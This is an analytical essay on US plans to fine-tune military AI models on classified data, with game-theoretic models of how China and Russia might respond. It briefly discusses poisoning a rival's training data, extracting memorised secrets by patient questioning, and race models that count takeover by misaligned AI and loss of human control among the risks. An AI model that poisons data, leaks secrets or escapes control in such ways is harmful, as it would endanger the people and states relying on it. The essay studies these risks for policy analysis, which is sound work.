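# Military AI trained on classified data: how China and Russia may respond to the United States

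## What the United States has announced about training models on classified data

Classified-data training changes an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, using secret government material. The US armed forces already run finished commercial models on secret networks. Training goes further because the model itself then contains traces of the secrets. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure facilities where AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified material, including intelligence. China and Russia might respond by training models on their own secrets, finding a cheaper way to reduce the American advantage, or seeking an agreement on limits, or they might not change their plans.

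President Trump rebranded the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) as the Department of War by executive order in 2025. The Pentagon's public moves on AI in 2026 include a strategy memorandum, a set of network agreements and some office chatbots. These are easy to confuse with the training plan, and a foreign intelligence service could confuse them too.

### Reading a secret and training on it

Developers train a large language model to predict the next word of a passage. After each prediction, the training software measures the error and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce it. After a very large number of adjustments, the developers stop training and the weights stay fixed. Running the finished model to answer a query, which engineers call inference, does not change them.

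An analyst on a secret network might ask a model about a foreign radar site. In retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, a search tool picks the few matching reports from a database, and software puts them in front of the question. The model answers from the combined text, and the system then discards the reports. The model itself does not change, so the next user gets the same one. The search tool can also check the analyst's clearance before it returns any reports.

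In fine-tuning, engineers take a finished model and train it further on a smaller, specialised body of text, in this case the reports. If w stands for the weights and x for a report, each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w; x). Here L measures how badly the model predicted x, ∇L gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Every later answer to every user comes from the changed weights, whereas retrieval uses x only as an input and leaves w unchanged.

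*The Collection Fallacy*, a 2026 law-journal article by Feldman, stresses that a fine-tuned model contains no copy of the documents, only a different set of numbers. But models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, particularly passages that recur often or contain statistically unusual sequences. Secret reporting is full of such sequences, including codenames and grid references, so there is some reason to expect the problem to be worse with it than with ordinary prose.

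Pre-training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes very large computing facilities, but fine-tuning needs much more modest ones. Robert Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, and Emily Goldman, a strategist at the National Security Agency, make this point in *From Data to Victory* (2026), published in an American military journal. A state that can get a good open model and has secrets of its own could therefore attempt to fine-tune the model on them.

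### The January memorandum

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, sent senior leaders an AI strategy memorandum telling them to build an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). He repeatedly described military AI as a race, without naming a rival country. He wrote that it "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future" and, in an instruction about software interfaces, referred to "the AI arms race".

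Hegseth said the United States should concentrate its investment on its advantages, including computing power, model design, capital markets and operational data from two decades of military and intelligence work "that no other military can replicate". He is surely right in the narrow sense that nobody else has the American archive from Iraq and Afghanistan. But it is much less clear how much that archive would help in a war against a large modern navy, and Russia has been gathering its own data in Ukraine.

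Hegseth also ordered the services to give the Chief Digital and AI Office, the Pentagon's central AI organisation, catalogues of their data at every level of classification within 30 days. He told the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security to ensure that intelligence data "receives parallel treatment", with "exploitation pathways" ready in the same 30 days. The AI office can order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and anyone who refuses its request must justify the refusal within seven days.

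In the memorandum, Hegseth does not order anyone to train a model on this material, and "exploitation" could just as well mean retrieval. But someone has to find, catalogue and release secret files before engineers can train on them, and these orders provide for those steps.

The sentence most likely to worry a safety researcher is Hegseth's claim, under the heading of speed, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment ordinarily means how well a model's behavior matches what the people responsible for it intend. Hegseth offered no evidence for this claim and did not say how much misalignment would be unacceptable. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute.

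Hegseth also demands that the military have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Training on classified data would make that deadline harder to meet. Fine-tuning applies to a particular set of weights, so with each new release, at least part of the classified training would have to be repeated and the result tested, or the military would fall behind the public version. Retrieval avoids this problem because engineers can connect the same database to a new model.

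Grossman and Goldman object to the race itself. They argue that the memorandum centres on the "latest and greatest" models and lacks a strategy for deciding where data analysis would bring the most military value. They think a good enough model in the right system is more useful than a better one that never leaves the laboratory.

### The plan reported in March

The account of training on classified data comes from a single unnamed US defence official cited by MIT Technology Review. According to The Decoder's summary of that article, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in accredited data centres, where engineers would pair a copy of a company's model with the classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Officials first want to test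 how well the models perform with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

Training a copy of the model should keep the secrets out of the version that the company sells to everyone else. It leaves open the commercial question of who owns the trained weights, since owning the data is not the same as owning the weights, and a company might well regard them as its own product.

Until then, according to The Decoder, models could read classified data but not learn from it. Some already answered questions in classified settings, for instance to analyse targets in Iran. Earlier training contracts covered older computer-vision models and commercially available data. The report was thus the first known sign that makers of large language models, such as OpenAI and xAI, might train directly on classified US data. It described plans under discussion, not a funded programme with a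 start date.

Trump gave some support to training on classified data in June, without mentioning it. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, he gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for computing power, which should include new AI facilities with "the appropriate high security requirements". He allowed agencies to deploy customised models, or develop their own, where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. He also ordered the defence and intelligence agencies to set up exchanges of data and models that users on several separate secure networks could reach. All of these measures would help with training on classified data, but nearly all would be just as useful for running very large finished models.

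### The network agreements and the office chatbots

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the first release named seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection. Officials added Oracle a few hours later. The final text, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, commits the companies to deploying their products at Impact Levels 6 and 7 "for lawful operational use".

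The Pentagon uses Impact Levels to sort cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5 is the highest level for sensitive, non-public data that are still unclassified (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Level 6 covers data up to Secret, and practitioners generally use Level 7 for data above that. *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (WinBuzzer, 2026), a trade-press article, describes Levels 6 and 7 more loosely as secret and highly sensitive systems.

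An Impact Level indicates where a model runs, but not whether anyone is changing its weights. A model at Level 7 can answer questions about top-secret files while its weights stay fixed. In its release, the Pentagon describes deploying and integrating AI capabilities but does not mention training them.

The full terms might settle the point, but the Pentagon has not published them. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth on 6 July that the department had given Congress and the public virtually no details of the contracts, and asked for the complete text by 20 July. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, a company that had not yet released a model publicly. Her ten questions deal mostly with surveillance, autonomous weapons and the choice of suppliers, and she did not ask whether the companies may train on classified data.

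More is known about the earlier contracts, because The Intercept sued to obtain them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on deals that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. Each deal was worth up to $200 million and paid for prototypes, which became the basis of the tools now on classified networks. Anthropic later insisted on contract terms prohibiting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon rejected the terms, designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems, as Vincent recounts, and Anthropic sued.

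Other products are for unclassified work. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, and a version of Grok to GenAI.mil, its in-house AI portal, where Google's Gemini was already available. Both additions are cleared for Level 5. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was added after months of security testing. According to Vincent, it will support planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms. A chatbot's military label is not evidence that it was trained on classified data. Nor is the use of AI to help manage the classification of documents, in a pilot that Lawrence (2026) covered in October in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*.

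### Whether training has begun

No known public source shows, up to early December 2026, that classified-data training has started. Several reports come close enough to cause confusion.

In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to those of other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him on soldiers who had tried Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT on the Maven targeting and intelligence system. His remarks are about the use of finished models. The article also refers to "military-tuned" models, but the ones officials described to Vincent were on GenAI.mil, where one of those officials complained of being unable even to build an agent.

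*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the contract papers include a clause seeking a custom version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected the clause and that the document is an early draft. A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Making a model refuse less often may well involve changing its weights, but engineers could do that without training it on classified data.

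Scale AI made Defense Llama by fine-tuning Meta's open Llama model. Feldman cites it as proof that fine-tuning for national security is already happening, and it runs on classified government networks. But Scale AI trained it on military doctrine, the law of war and guides from the intelligence agencies, which are reference works rather than the kind of surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the March plan.

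The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that nothing has happened. Hegseth's memorandum has a classified annex, Trump ordered one for his own memorandum, and the Pentagon would have good reason to start without saying so. A foreign planner has to allow for that and may assume that work is under way.

### What the Pentagon could gain

The case for training is that public text leaves out most of what a military analyst needs. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military* suggests that a model trained on classified data might give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past events the public never heard of. Retrieval can supply some of the missing information, but Feldman argues that it adds delay, depends on a well-kept database, and may not match a fine-tuned model's fluency in a specialised task. Nobody has published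 a test comparing the two on secret material.

Good data may be scarcer than Hegseth's talk of a data advantage implies. In fields such as warfighting, Grossman and Goldman write, the lack of large amounts of high-quality data is "a fundamental limitation". They contrast this with computer code, where models became strong because examples are plentiful and answers are fairly easy to check. Nobody can quickly test whether a campaign plan works, and twenty years of intelligence reports will include many that were wrong.

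But Grossman and Goldman also argue that better data can make up for having less of it, and that small specialised models often match or outperform the largest ones in their own field. If some of the secret archive is clean and well labelled, such as satellite images with confirmed identifications, training on that part could be worthwhile even if the rest is useless. Starting with commercial satellite images therefore seems sensible, since analysts can check the answers.

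An enemy can also poison the data, which Grossman and Goldman list among the ways to attack an opponent's analysis. Intelligence agencies are especially exposed because much of what they collect comes from people and systems the other side may control.

### Leakage between people with different clearances

A security clearance lets an officer read classified material only up to a certain level, and only what the officer's job requires. A retrieval tool can enforce these limits by checking each user's permissions. A fine-tuned model has no equivalent check, because its weights blend everything in the training set. An officer with access to the model might therefore extract, by accident or by patient questioning, a detail from a file that the officer has no right to open.

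Even running finished models without leaking classified information, which is simpler than training them on it, has created an industry. Fortune (2026) describes a handful of little-known companies that do this work for defence and intelligence agencies. The entrepreneur Nicolas Chaillan estimates the market at about $2 billion.

Engineers can reduce the risk that a fine-tuned model will reveal its training data, but they can't eliminate it. They can add random noise during training so that no single document strongly affects the model (differential privacy), filter its answers, try to extract training data from it before release, and log its output afterwards. Feldman thinks these measures together greatly reduce the risk, though he admits that none is perfect. Most of that discussion concerns personal information, where a filter can look for names and numbers. A filter for secrets would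 need some description of each secret, so the filter would need protection too.

The sure remedy is to train a separate model for each compartment and limit its use to people with access to all of its training data. But that splits the data into smaller sets, when good data are already scarce. It would also defeat much of the purpose of Trump's exchanges of models between secure networks. Sharing a model trained on classified data more widely makes it more useful, but also lets more people query it. Theft would also do more damage, since whoever copied the weights would have traces of every document used in training.

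### Whether training counts as "collection"

American law adds another difficulty. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, governs how intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information, especially about "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and many American organisations). Each agency follows detailed guidelines approved by the Attorney General. These generally treat information as "collected" once a part of the agency receives it.

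By that test, an agency has collected its reports long before a model is trained on them. The legal status of the trained weights is still unsettled. If the weights count as a store of the original information, the rules on keeping, searching and sharing that information apply to the model wherever it is used.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued interim guidance in November 2024. Under it, an agency that buys a commercial model is not deemed to have collected the personal data in the training set, as long as it cannot access those data in their original form. But an agency that modifies a model with information the guidelines cover must have an authorised purpose, consult its lawyers and its chief AI officer beforehand, and comply with the rules on use, querying, retention and dissemination. If the data come from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance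 Act, the agency must also coordinate with the Justice Department. Rules for searching a database may also apply to each prompt a user types.

Feldman goes through the Pentagon's own guidelines to show how badly they fit a model trained on classified data. The guidelines generally let an agency keep unevaluated information about US persons for no more than five years. The only reliable way to remove one document's influence from a model's billions of weights is to train it again, so a single expired file could force the agency to discard the whole model. The sharing rules would require every user to hold clearance for the entire training set. The guidelines also call for a written justification for each search, which makes little sense when a model is generating text rather than looking up records.

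Feldman concludes that cautious agency lawyers will read the guidance as ruling out in-house training, and proposes a safe harbour for models that pass tests against memorisation. The argument is persuasive about deletion, where the rule requires something nearly impossible, but weaker on sharing. If a model can occasionally repeat a secret, limiting its users to people who may see that secret is clumsy but not incoherent.

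The order also affects some kinds of data more than others, because the guidelines are strictest about information on Americans. Intercepted communications contain much more of this information than satellite images of foreign airfields, which contain very little. This will most likely steer early training towards imagery and foreign military data. Hegseth's board might try to waive some of the rules, but it is unclear whether its power extends to guidelines that the Attorney General approves, and it has no power over statutes such as the surveillance act. The intelligence office promised to review its guidance every six months, but Feldman found no public revision.

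### A precedent in Israel

At least one intelligence service appears to have already trained a model on classified data. In March 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, had built a large language model on intercepted Arabic phone calls and text messages, most of them from surveillance of Palestinians in the occupied territories. The unit wanted a chatbot-like tool that could answer questions about the people it monitors. The reporters' sources said training was still going on in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had put the model to use.

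The unit built the model itself, whereas the Pentagon would bring in a company's best model and adapt it. The unit also had a specific gap to fill, because commercial models of the time handled formal written Arabic much better than the spoken dialects in the intercepts. The case is a good example of secret data supplying something the public internet lacks, but it offers little evidence about whether a model improves from reading finished intelligence reports in English.

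Israel also had its own reasons and enemies, and it started training models on classified data well before anyone reported an American plan to do so. Its decision shows that a state with a large store of intercepts and capable engineers may do this without an American example to copy, but Israel is an ally, so its decision cannot show how a rival would behave.

### What the evidence has to answer

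Hegseth treated the existence of an arms race as settled. In an arms race, two or more rival states build up their forces unusually fast, each at least partly because of the other's build-up, a pattern called action and reaction. The alternative is parallel modernisation, in which rivals build similar forces for their own reasons and would do so without each other. The two can look identical because in both, similar programmes can appear in several countries at about the same time.

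If rivals are reacting to the United States, American restraint could slow them down, and American haste may leave everyone less safe, an outcome theorists call the security dilemma. If they are modernising in parallel, an American pause would change little in China or Russia. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) was examining the May agreements by June, but Chinese scholars would study American military AI in either case, so their attention alone does not show which explanation is right. Better evidence would be a programme that began, grew or changed direction after the American announcements in a way that earlier plans cannot explain.

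The first question is whether China and Russia would have trained models on their own secrets whatever the United States did. The second is how they would respond to the United States, if at all. They could match it by building the same kind of model, or offset the American model by other means, such as feeding it false data, stealing its weights or investing in a different weapon.

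## Formal models of how one state's build-up affects another's

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races with a pair of equations that include both each state's reaction to the other's build-up and its own reasons to arm. He tried them on military budgets from the years before the First World War. The equations are still the usual starting point for theories of arms races, and they help show what evidence could settle whether China or Russia is reacting to the United States.

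### Richardson's equations

Let x be the amount of arms one state has and y the amount its rival has. Richardson described how fast each amount changes:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

Here, a measures how strongly the first state reacts to its rival's arms, m measures how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it, and g measures any pressure to arm that would remain if the rival had no arms. The rival's corresponding coefficients are b, n and h. *Lewis F Richardson*, an essay from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, calls the rival's arms the threat and a state's own arms the burden. Richardson thought of g and h as grievances, but they can equally represent ambition or habit.

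For military AI, x might be American spending on training military models, including training on classified data. The coefficient a would be the American reaction to reports of Chinese or Russian models, and b the reaction in the other direction. The burdens m and n would cover chips, electricity, engineers with security clearances and the labour of cleaning old files. Everything else would go into g and h, such as long-standing modernisation plans, companies that want contracts, and officers who think the software would help them. In Hegseth's January memorandum, the talk of a race belongs with a, but the wish to exploit the archive from Iraq and Afghanistan belongs with g because it would make sense without any rival.

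Arms stop changing when both rates are zero. Solving the equations gives:

x = (ng + ah) / (mn − ab)

y = (mh + bg) / (mn − ab)

The two states settle at these levels only if mn > ab, meaning the combined burdens outweigh the combined reactions. If ab is larger, each increase provokes a bigger one in return and both sides' arms grow without limit. In practice, something outside the equations, such as bankruptcy, a treaty or a war, would stop the growth.

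Suppose that a = b = 0.5, m = n = 1 and g = h = 1. Both states' arms then settle at 2. If the first state's own reasons to arm grow stronger, raising g to 2, its arms settle at 3.33 and its rival's at 2.67. The rival's arms have increased by a third although its own motives have not changed. Of the first state's increase of 1.33, 1 comes directly from its stronger motives and 0.33 from its response to the rival's increase.

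In parallel modernisation, a and b are both zero, so neither side reacts to the other. If m = n = 0.5 and g = h = 1, both sides again settle at 2. If they start from nothing, their arms also grow along the same curve as in the first example. The two cases differ only when one side changes its build-up for reasons of its own. Under parallel modernisation, raising g to 2 takes the first state to 4 and leaves its rival at 2.

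Secrecy also matters, because a state reacts to what it believes its rival has. If both states in the first example overestimate each other's arms by half, the effective reactions rise from 0.5 to 0.75 and both settle at 4, twice the original level. If each believes the other has double its true arms, ab equals mn and there is no resting point. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that rivals may react in this way to rumours of a breakthrough in advanced AI. A completely secret programme would provoke no reaction, but the Pentagon has disclosed the outline of its plan without its extent, so rivals could easily overestimate it.

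Deciding what x should count is also hard, because AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Richardson's equations also capture only responses in kind. If China responded to an American model by stealing its weights or feeding it false data, China's spending on training might not change, and b would look like zero even though China had reacted strongly.

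### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Richardson's states react mechanically. In game theory, each state chooses what to do according to what it expects the other to do. Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to adopt classified-data training or hold back, and that each gets these payoffs:

| | Rival restrains | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Adopt** | 3 | 2 |

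Each state does best when both hold back, since that saves money and avoids new dangers, and worst when it holds back while the other builds up. Theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though each is tempted to chase a passing hare.

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. The expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from adoption. Restraint does at least as well when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. A state that prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome will therefore still adopt if it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival will.

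If the United States firmly and publicly decided to adopt, a planner in Beijing would put p at zero. Adoption would then have a payoff of 2 and restraint a payoff of 0, so China would adopt. A report that the United States was discussing such plans could be enough. If it lowered the planner's estimate of p from 0.8 to 0.6, the payoff from restraint would fall from 3.2 to 2.4 and the payoff from adoption only from 2.8 to 2.6, so China would switch from restraint to adoption. If the planner had already put p at 0.5, China would have adopted without the report.

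The announcement also makes no difference if adopting alone pays 5. Adoption is then worth 2 + 3p, which exceeds 4p for every p. In this game, the prisoner's dilemma, each side adopts whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 2 when they could have had 4. American restraint would not bring Chinese restraint, because China would get 5 by adopting alone and only 4 by restraining too. To change the outcome, the two states would have to change the payoffs, for example with penalties for breaking an agreement.

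Even in the stag hunt, a promise of restraint is weak evidence that a state will keep it. A state that intends to adopt gets 3 if its rival restrains itself and only 2 if its rival also adopts, so it wants its rival to believe its promise, just as an honest state does. The value of a promise therefore depends largely on whether inspectors could check it without learning the secrets themselves.

### Jervis's security dilemma

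Whether the payoff from adopting alone is 3 or 5 depends partly on the technology. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of this in a 1978 article on cooperation under the security dilemma. A state that arms only to protect itself can still make its neighbours less safe, and their response may leave it worse off. Jervis argued that the severity of this dilemma depends on two variables.

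How one state's build-up affects another's depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending. If it is, a state gains a lot by striking first and cannot safely wait to see what its rival intends. If defending is easier, each side can protect itself without building enough to threaten the other.

The other variable is whether an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If so, a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying only defensive weapons, and an aggressor's purchases reveal its own. Otherwise, every purchase is ambiguous. The situation is most dangerous when offence has the advantage and the forces look alike, and safest when defence has the advantage and the forces look different. If defence has the advantage but the forces look alike, the dilemma remains but is usually tolerable. If offence has the advantage but the forces look different, states get some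 warning of aggression.

Other states would find it hard to tell whether a model trained on classified data is meant for offence or defence. If engineers fine-tune a model on years of classified satellite images until it can recognise a missile launcher under camouflage netting, the same weights can warn of an attack or pick out targets for one. Whether the use is offensive depends on what an officer asks the model and which weapons are connected to its output. A foreign observer can count tanks even if their purpose is unclear, but cannot see the training data and may not know whether any training took place. The problem is worse because early training will probably focus on imagery and foreign military data, which a rival would associate with targeting.

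It is less clear whether such a model would favour offence. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, exposing a state's nuclear deterrent to a first strike. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent system. Better recognition also helps defenders, because it makes an attack harder to prepare unseen. The answer may differ between pairs of rivals. China relies partly on mobile launchers and has a smaller nuclear arsenal than the United States, so it has more reason to fear American skill at finding launchers than the United States has to fear China's.

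States' beliefs about the balance between offence and defence could matter more than the actual balance. Rendall and colleagues argue that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. A Chinese planner who cannot see what the American model does, and assumes that it favours attack, will behave as if Jervis's worst case were true.

### Races in which the technology can harm everyone

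In Richardson's equations, a state's arms threaten only its rival. Several economists and philosophers have modelled races in which the winner's technology might also cause a disaster for everyone, and in which competitors that take more care advance more slowly.

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters a lot, so reducing safety gains a team little.

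Armstrong and colleagues solved for the equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its own safety level. They did this for three states of knowledge. When no team knows any capabilities, even its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. When everyone knows everything, the leader wins and sets its safety at Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-placed team. Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives these probabilities of disaster:

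| Enmity e | Weight of capability μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The danger is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to skimp on safety, and so does a leader that discovers its rival is close behind. But no military could remain ignorant of its own models' abilities for long, so the last two columns matter most. Knowing the rival's capability as well adds to the danger between bitter enemies when μ is large, but can reduce it between milder rivals. Extra competitors usually increase the danger. Adding a third team to the first row, as Russia might join the United States and China, raises the three probabilities to 33, 50 and 53 percent.

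A later model, in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023), weakens the case for secrecy. It uses a similar set-up, with two states developing a dangerous military technology, but drops the assumption that the better performer always wins. A lead only improves a state's odds, and it helps more when the race is more "decisive". A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 and more than 99 percent at 10. In the model, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the extra danger when they learn they are close.

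In both models, the competitors choose their safety once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster grows as the leading firm's capability moves further ahead of safety. If mutual racing made both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year, and safety research advanced at half the top speed of development, slowing to the pace of safety research would reduce each firm's profit growth by 5 percentage points. Both firms would then do better by slowing down if racing carried a yearly disaster risk above about 5 percent.

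Each firm might still be tempted to run ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can last, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, much as in the stag hunt. A firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion because they modelled a single contest, in which seeing a close rival is a reason to cut corners. In a long rivalry, seeing the rival also lets each side respond when the other speeds up. Competition between American and Chinese military models, with new versions every few months, looks more like the long rivalry. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries, though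 they modelled firms that maximise profit.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) has a more pessimistic model of rivalry between states. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at practically every intellectual task.) In the model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number that measures how intense the rivalry is. Aligning a system slows the growth of its capability, so each state cuts alignment to the lowest workable level, below what would be best for the world. Hegseth made a similar judgement when he put speed ahead of alignment.

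Catalini and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, but their security formula alone does not quite produce one. If both states raise their capability from 10 to 15 and ψ is 0.8, each state's security rises from 2 to 3. Mutual racing leaves both worse off only when ψ exceeds 1. At 1.2, for example, security falls from −2 to −3. The value of ψ does not affect the decision to race, because a state cannot control its rival's capability and always gains by raising its own. The missing element is the harm from misaligned systems, which Catalini and colleagues describe as a more distant danger than defeat and leave out of the formula. Because the formula has no penalty for misalignment, the states' neglect of alignment is unsurprising.

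Including a shared disaster in a model does not always produce restraint either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's choice, so each is driven by the fear that the other will get there first. Restraint depends on whether one state can reduce the danger by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's game it can, because a pause by the leader lets safety catch up. If the rival would cause the same disaster anyway, a pause gains nothing.

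According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits until it catches up before using a risky technology. This could apply to Russia if its AI models are well behind.

All of these results should be applied to classified-data training with some caution. Armstrong and colleagues assumed a finish line and an enormous prize for the winner. Training a model to interpret radar reports somewhat better than last year's involves neither. The pressure to cut corners on safety should therefore be weaker than in a race for AGI, unless leaders come to see military models as steps towards AGI.

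### The case for racing

Advocates of racing usually argue that if AGI is feasible soon and would let one state dominate all others, and if rivals are already pursuing it, the safest course is to get it first. They also argue that slowing down would slow safety work, because safety researchers need powerful models to study. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to work on safety.

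Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept most of these premises at first and then change the payoffs in three steps. The last column of this table applies the calculation from the stag hunt to their numbers:

| Stage of the argument | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Chance of rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None is enough |
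| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None is enough |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100%, for a tie |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

They lower the value of mutual racing because speed raises several risks, including takeover by misaligned AI, misuse, preventive war and nuclear instability. Aligning the first AGI would remove only the first of these. They also argue that much safety research is useless to a developer who cannot stop. A test showing that a model is dangerous does little good if the developer must release it anyway to compete. If development is twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it.

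Next, they lower the value of winning the race, because dominance may require a very large lead and a rival can shrink the lead by stealing the model or sabotaging data centres. The table shows that a state that accepts both steps would still race or, at best, be indifferent between racing and restraint. The case for restraint therefore depends on the final step, where cooperation raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5.

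Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sensibly warn readers to trust only the ranking of their payoffs, but a government cannot decide what to do from the ranking alone. If mutual restraint were worth 3.1, the ranking would stay the same, but restraint would be the better choice only if the rival restrained with a probability of at least 91 percent. They have a good argument that mutual restraint may be the best outcome, but they have not shown that a government could be confident enough in its rival to choose restraint.

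They reply that racing makes a rival more likely to race, while agreements with checks and penalties make it less likely. This is a strong objection to treating p, the probability that the rival races, as fixed, as advocates of racing often do. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

They mention that the harm from racing might be worse than a rival's dominance. If so, mutual racing should score below 0. Putting −1 in the first row of the table turns the game into chicken, in which the best reply to a rival determined to race is to hold back. An American announcement could then deter China instead of provoking it. This would be a good theoretical argument for racing openly, but it works only if Chinese leaders fear a mutual race more than American dominance. If both governments commit to racing in the hope that the other will yield, both get the worst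 result, and a government that reasons as Hegseth did would not yield.

The same public decision can therefore provoke a rival in a stag hunt, leave its plans unchanged in a prisoner's dilemma and deter it in a game of chicken.

Rendall and colleagues respond directly to Aschenbrenner. They see three risks in a race to superintelligence: the United States could lose, the contest could start a war, or people could lose control of the technology. A lead helps with control only if the leader uses it to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. China would also have to accept American superiority without attacking first. They acknowledge that an attack may not happen, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and two nuclear powers have strong reasons not to attack each other.

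Their most useful suggestion is to share safety methods, which requires no trust. No state wants its rival to lose control of a powerful AI, so each has an interest in sharing these methods, even unilaterally. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Similar sharing would make adoption by both sides less dangerous without requiring either to hold back. But it would not reduce the danger from a targeting model that works as its owners intend.

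The potential gains and dangers are both smaller when states train AI on classified data than when they race to superintelligence. A fine-tuned intelligence model is unlikely to bring world domination or escape human control by itself, so the arguments for and against racing are both weaker here. The risk of war through miscalculation weakens least, because it requires only that a rival fear what the model might do.

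### Where the numbers come from

The payoffs in these games are assumed rather than measured. The stag hunt's values of 4, 3, 2 and 0 are illustrative, and raising a single payoff from 3 to 5 reverses the advice that follows from the game. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that capabilities are evenly spread and that all teams feel the same enmity. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further than most by calibrating a model to a "takeoff", a period of very rapid AI progress. It separates the pressure to race into impatience, the harm that one racer's accidents do to others, and the contest itself. Its estimates still depend on how the modeller expects a takeoff to unfold.

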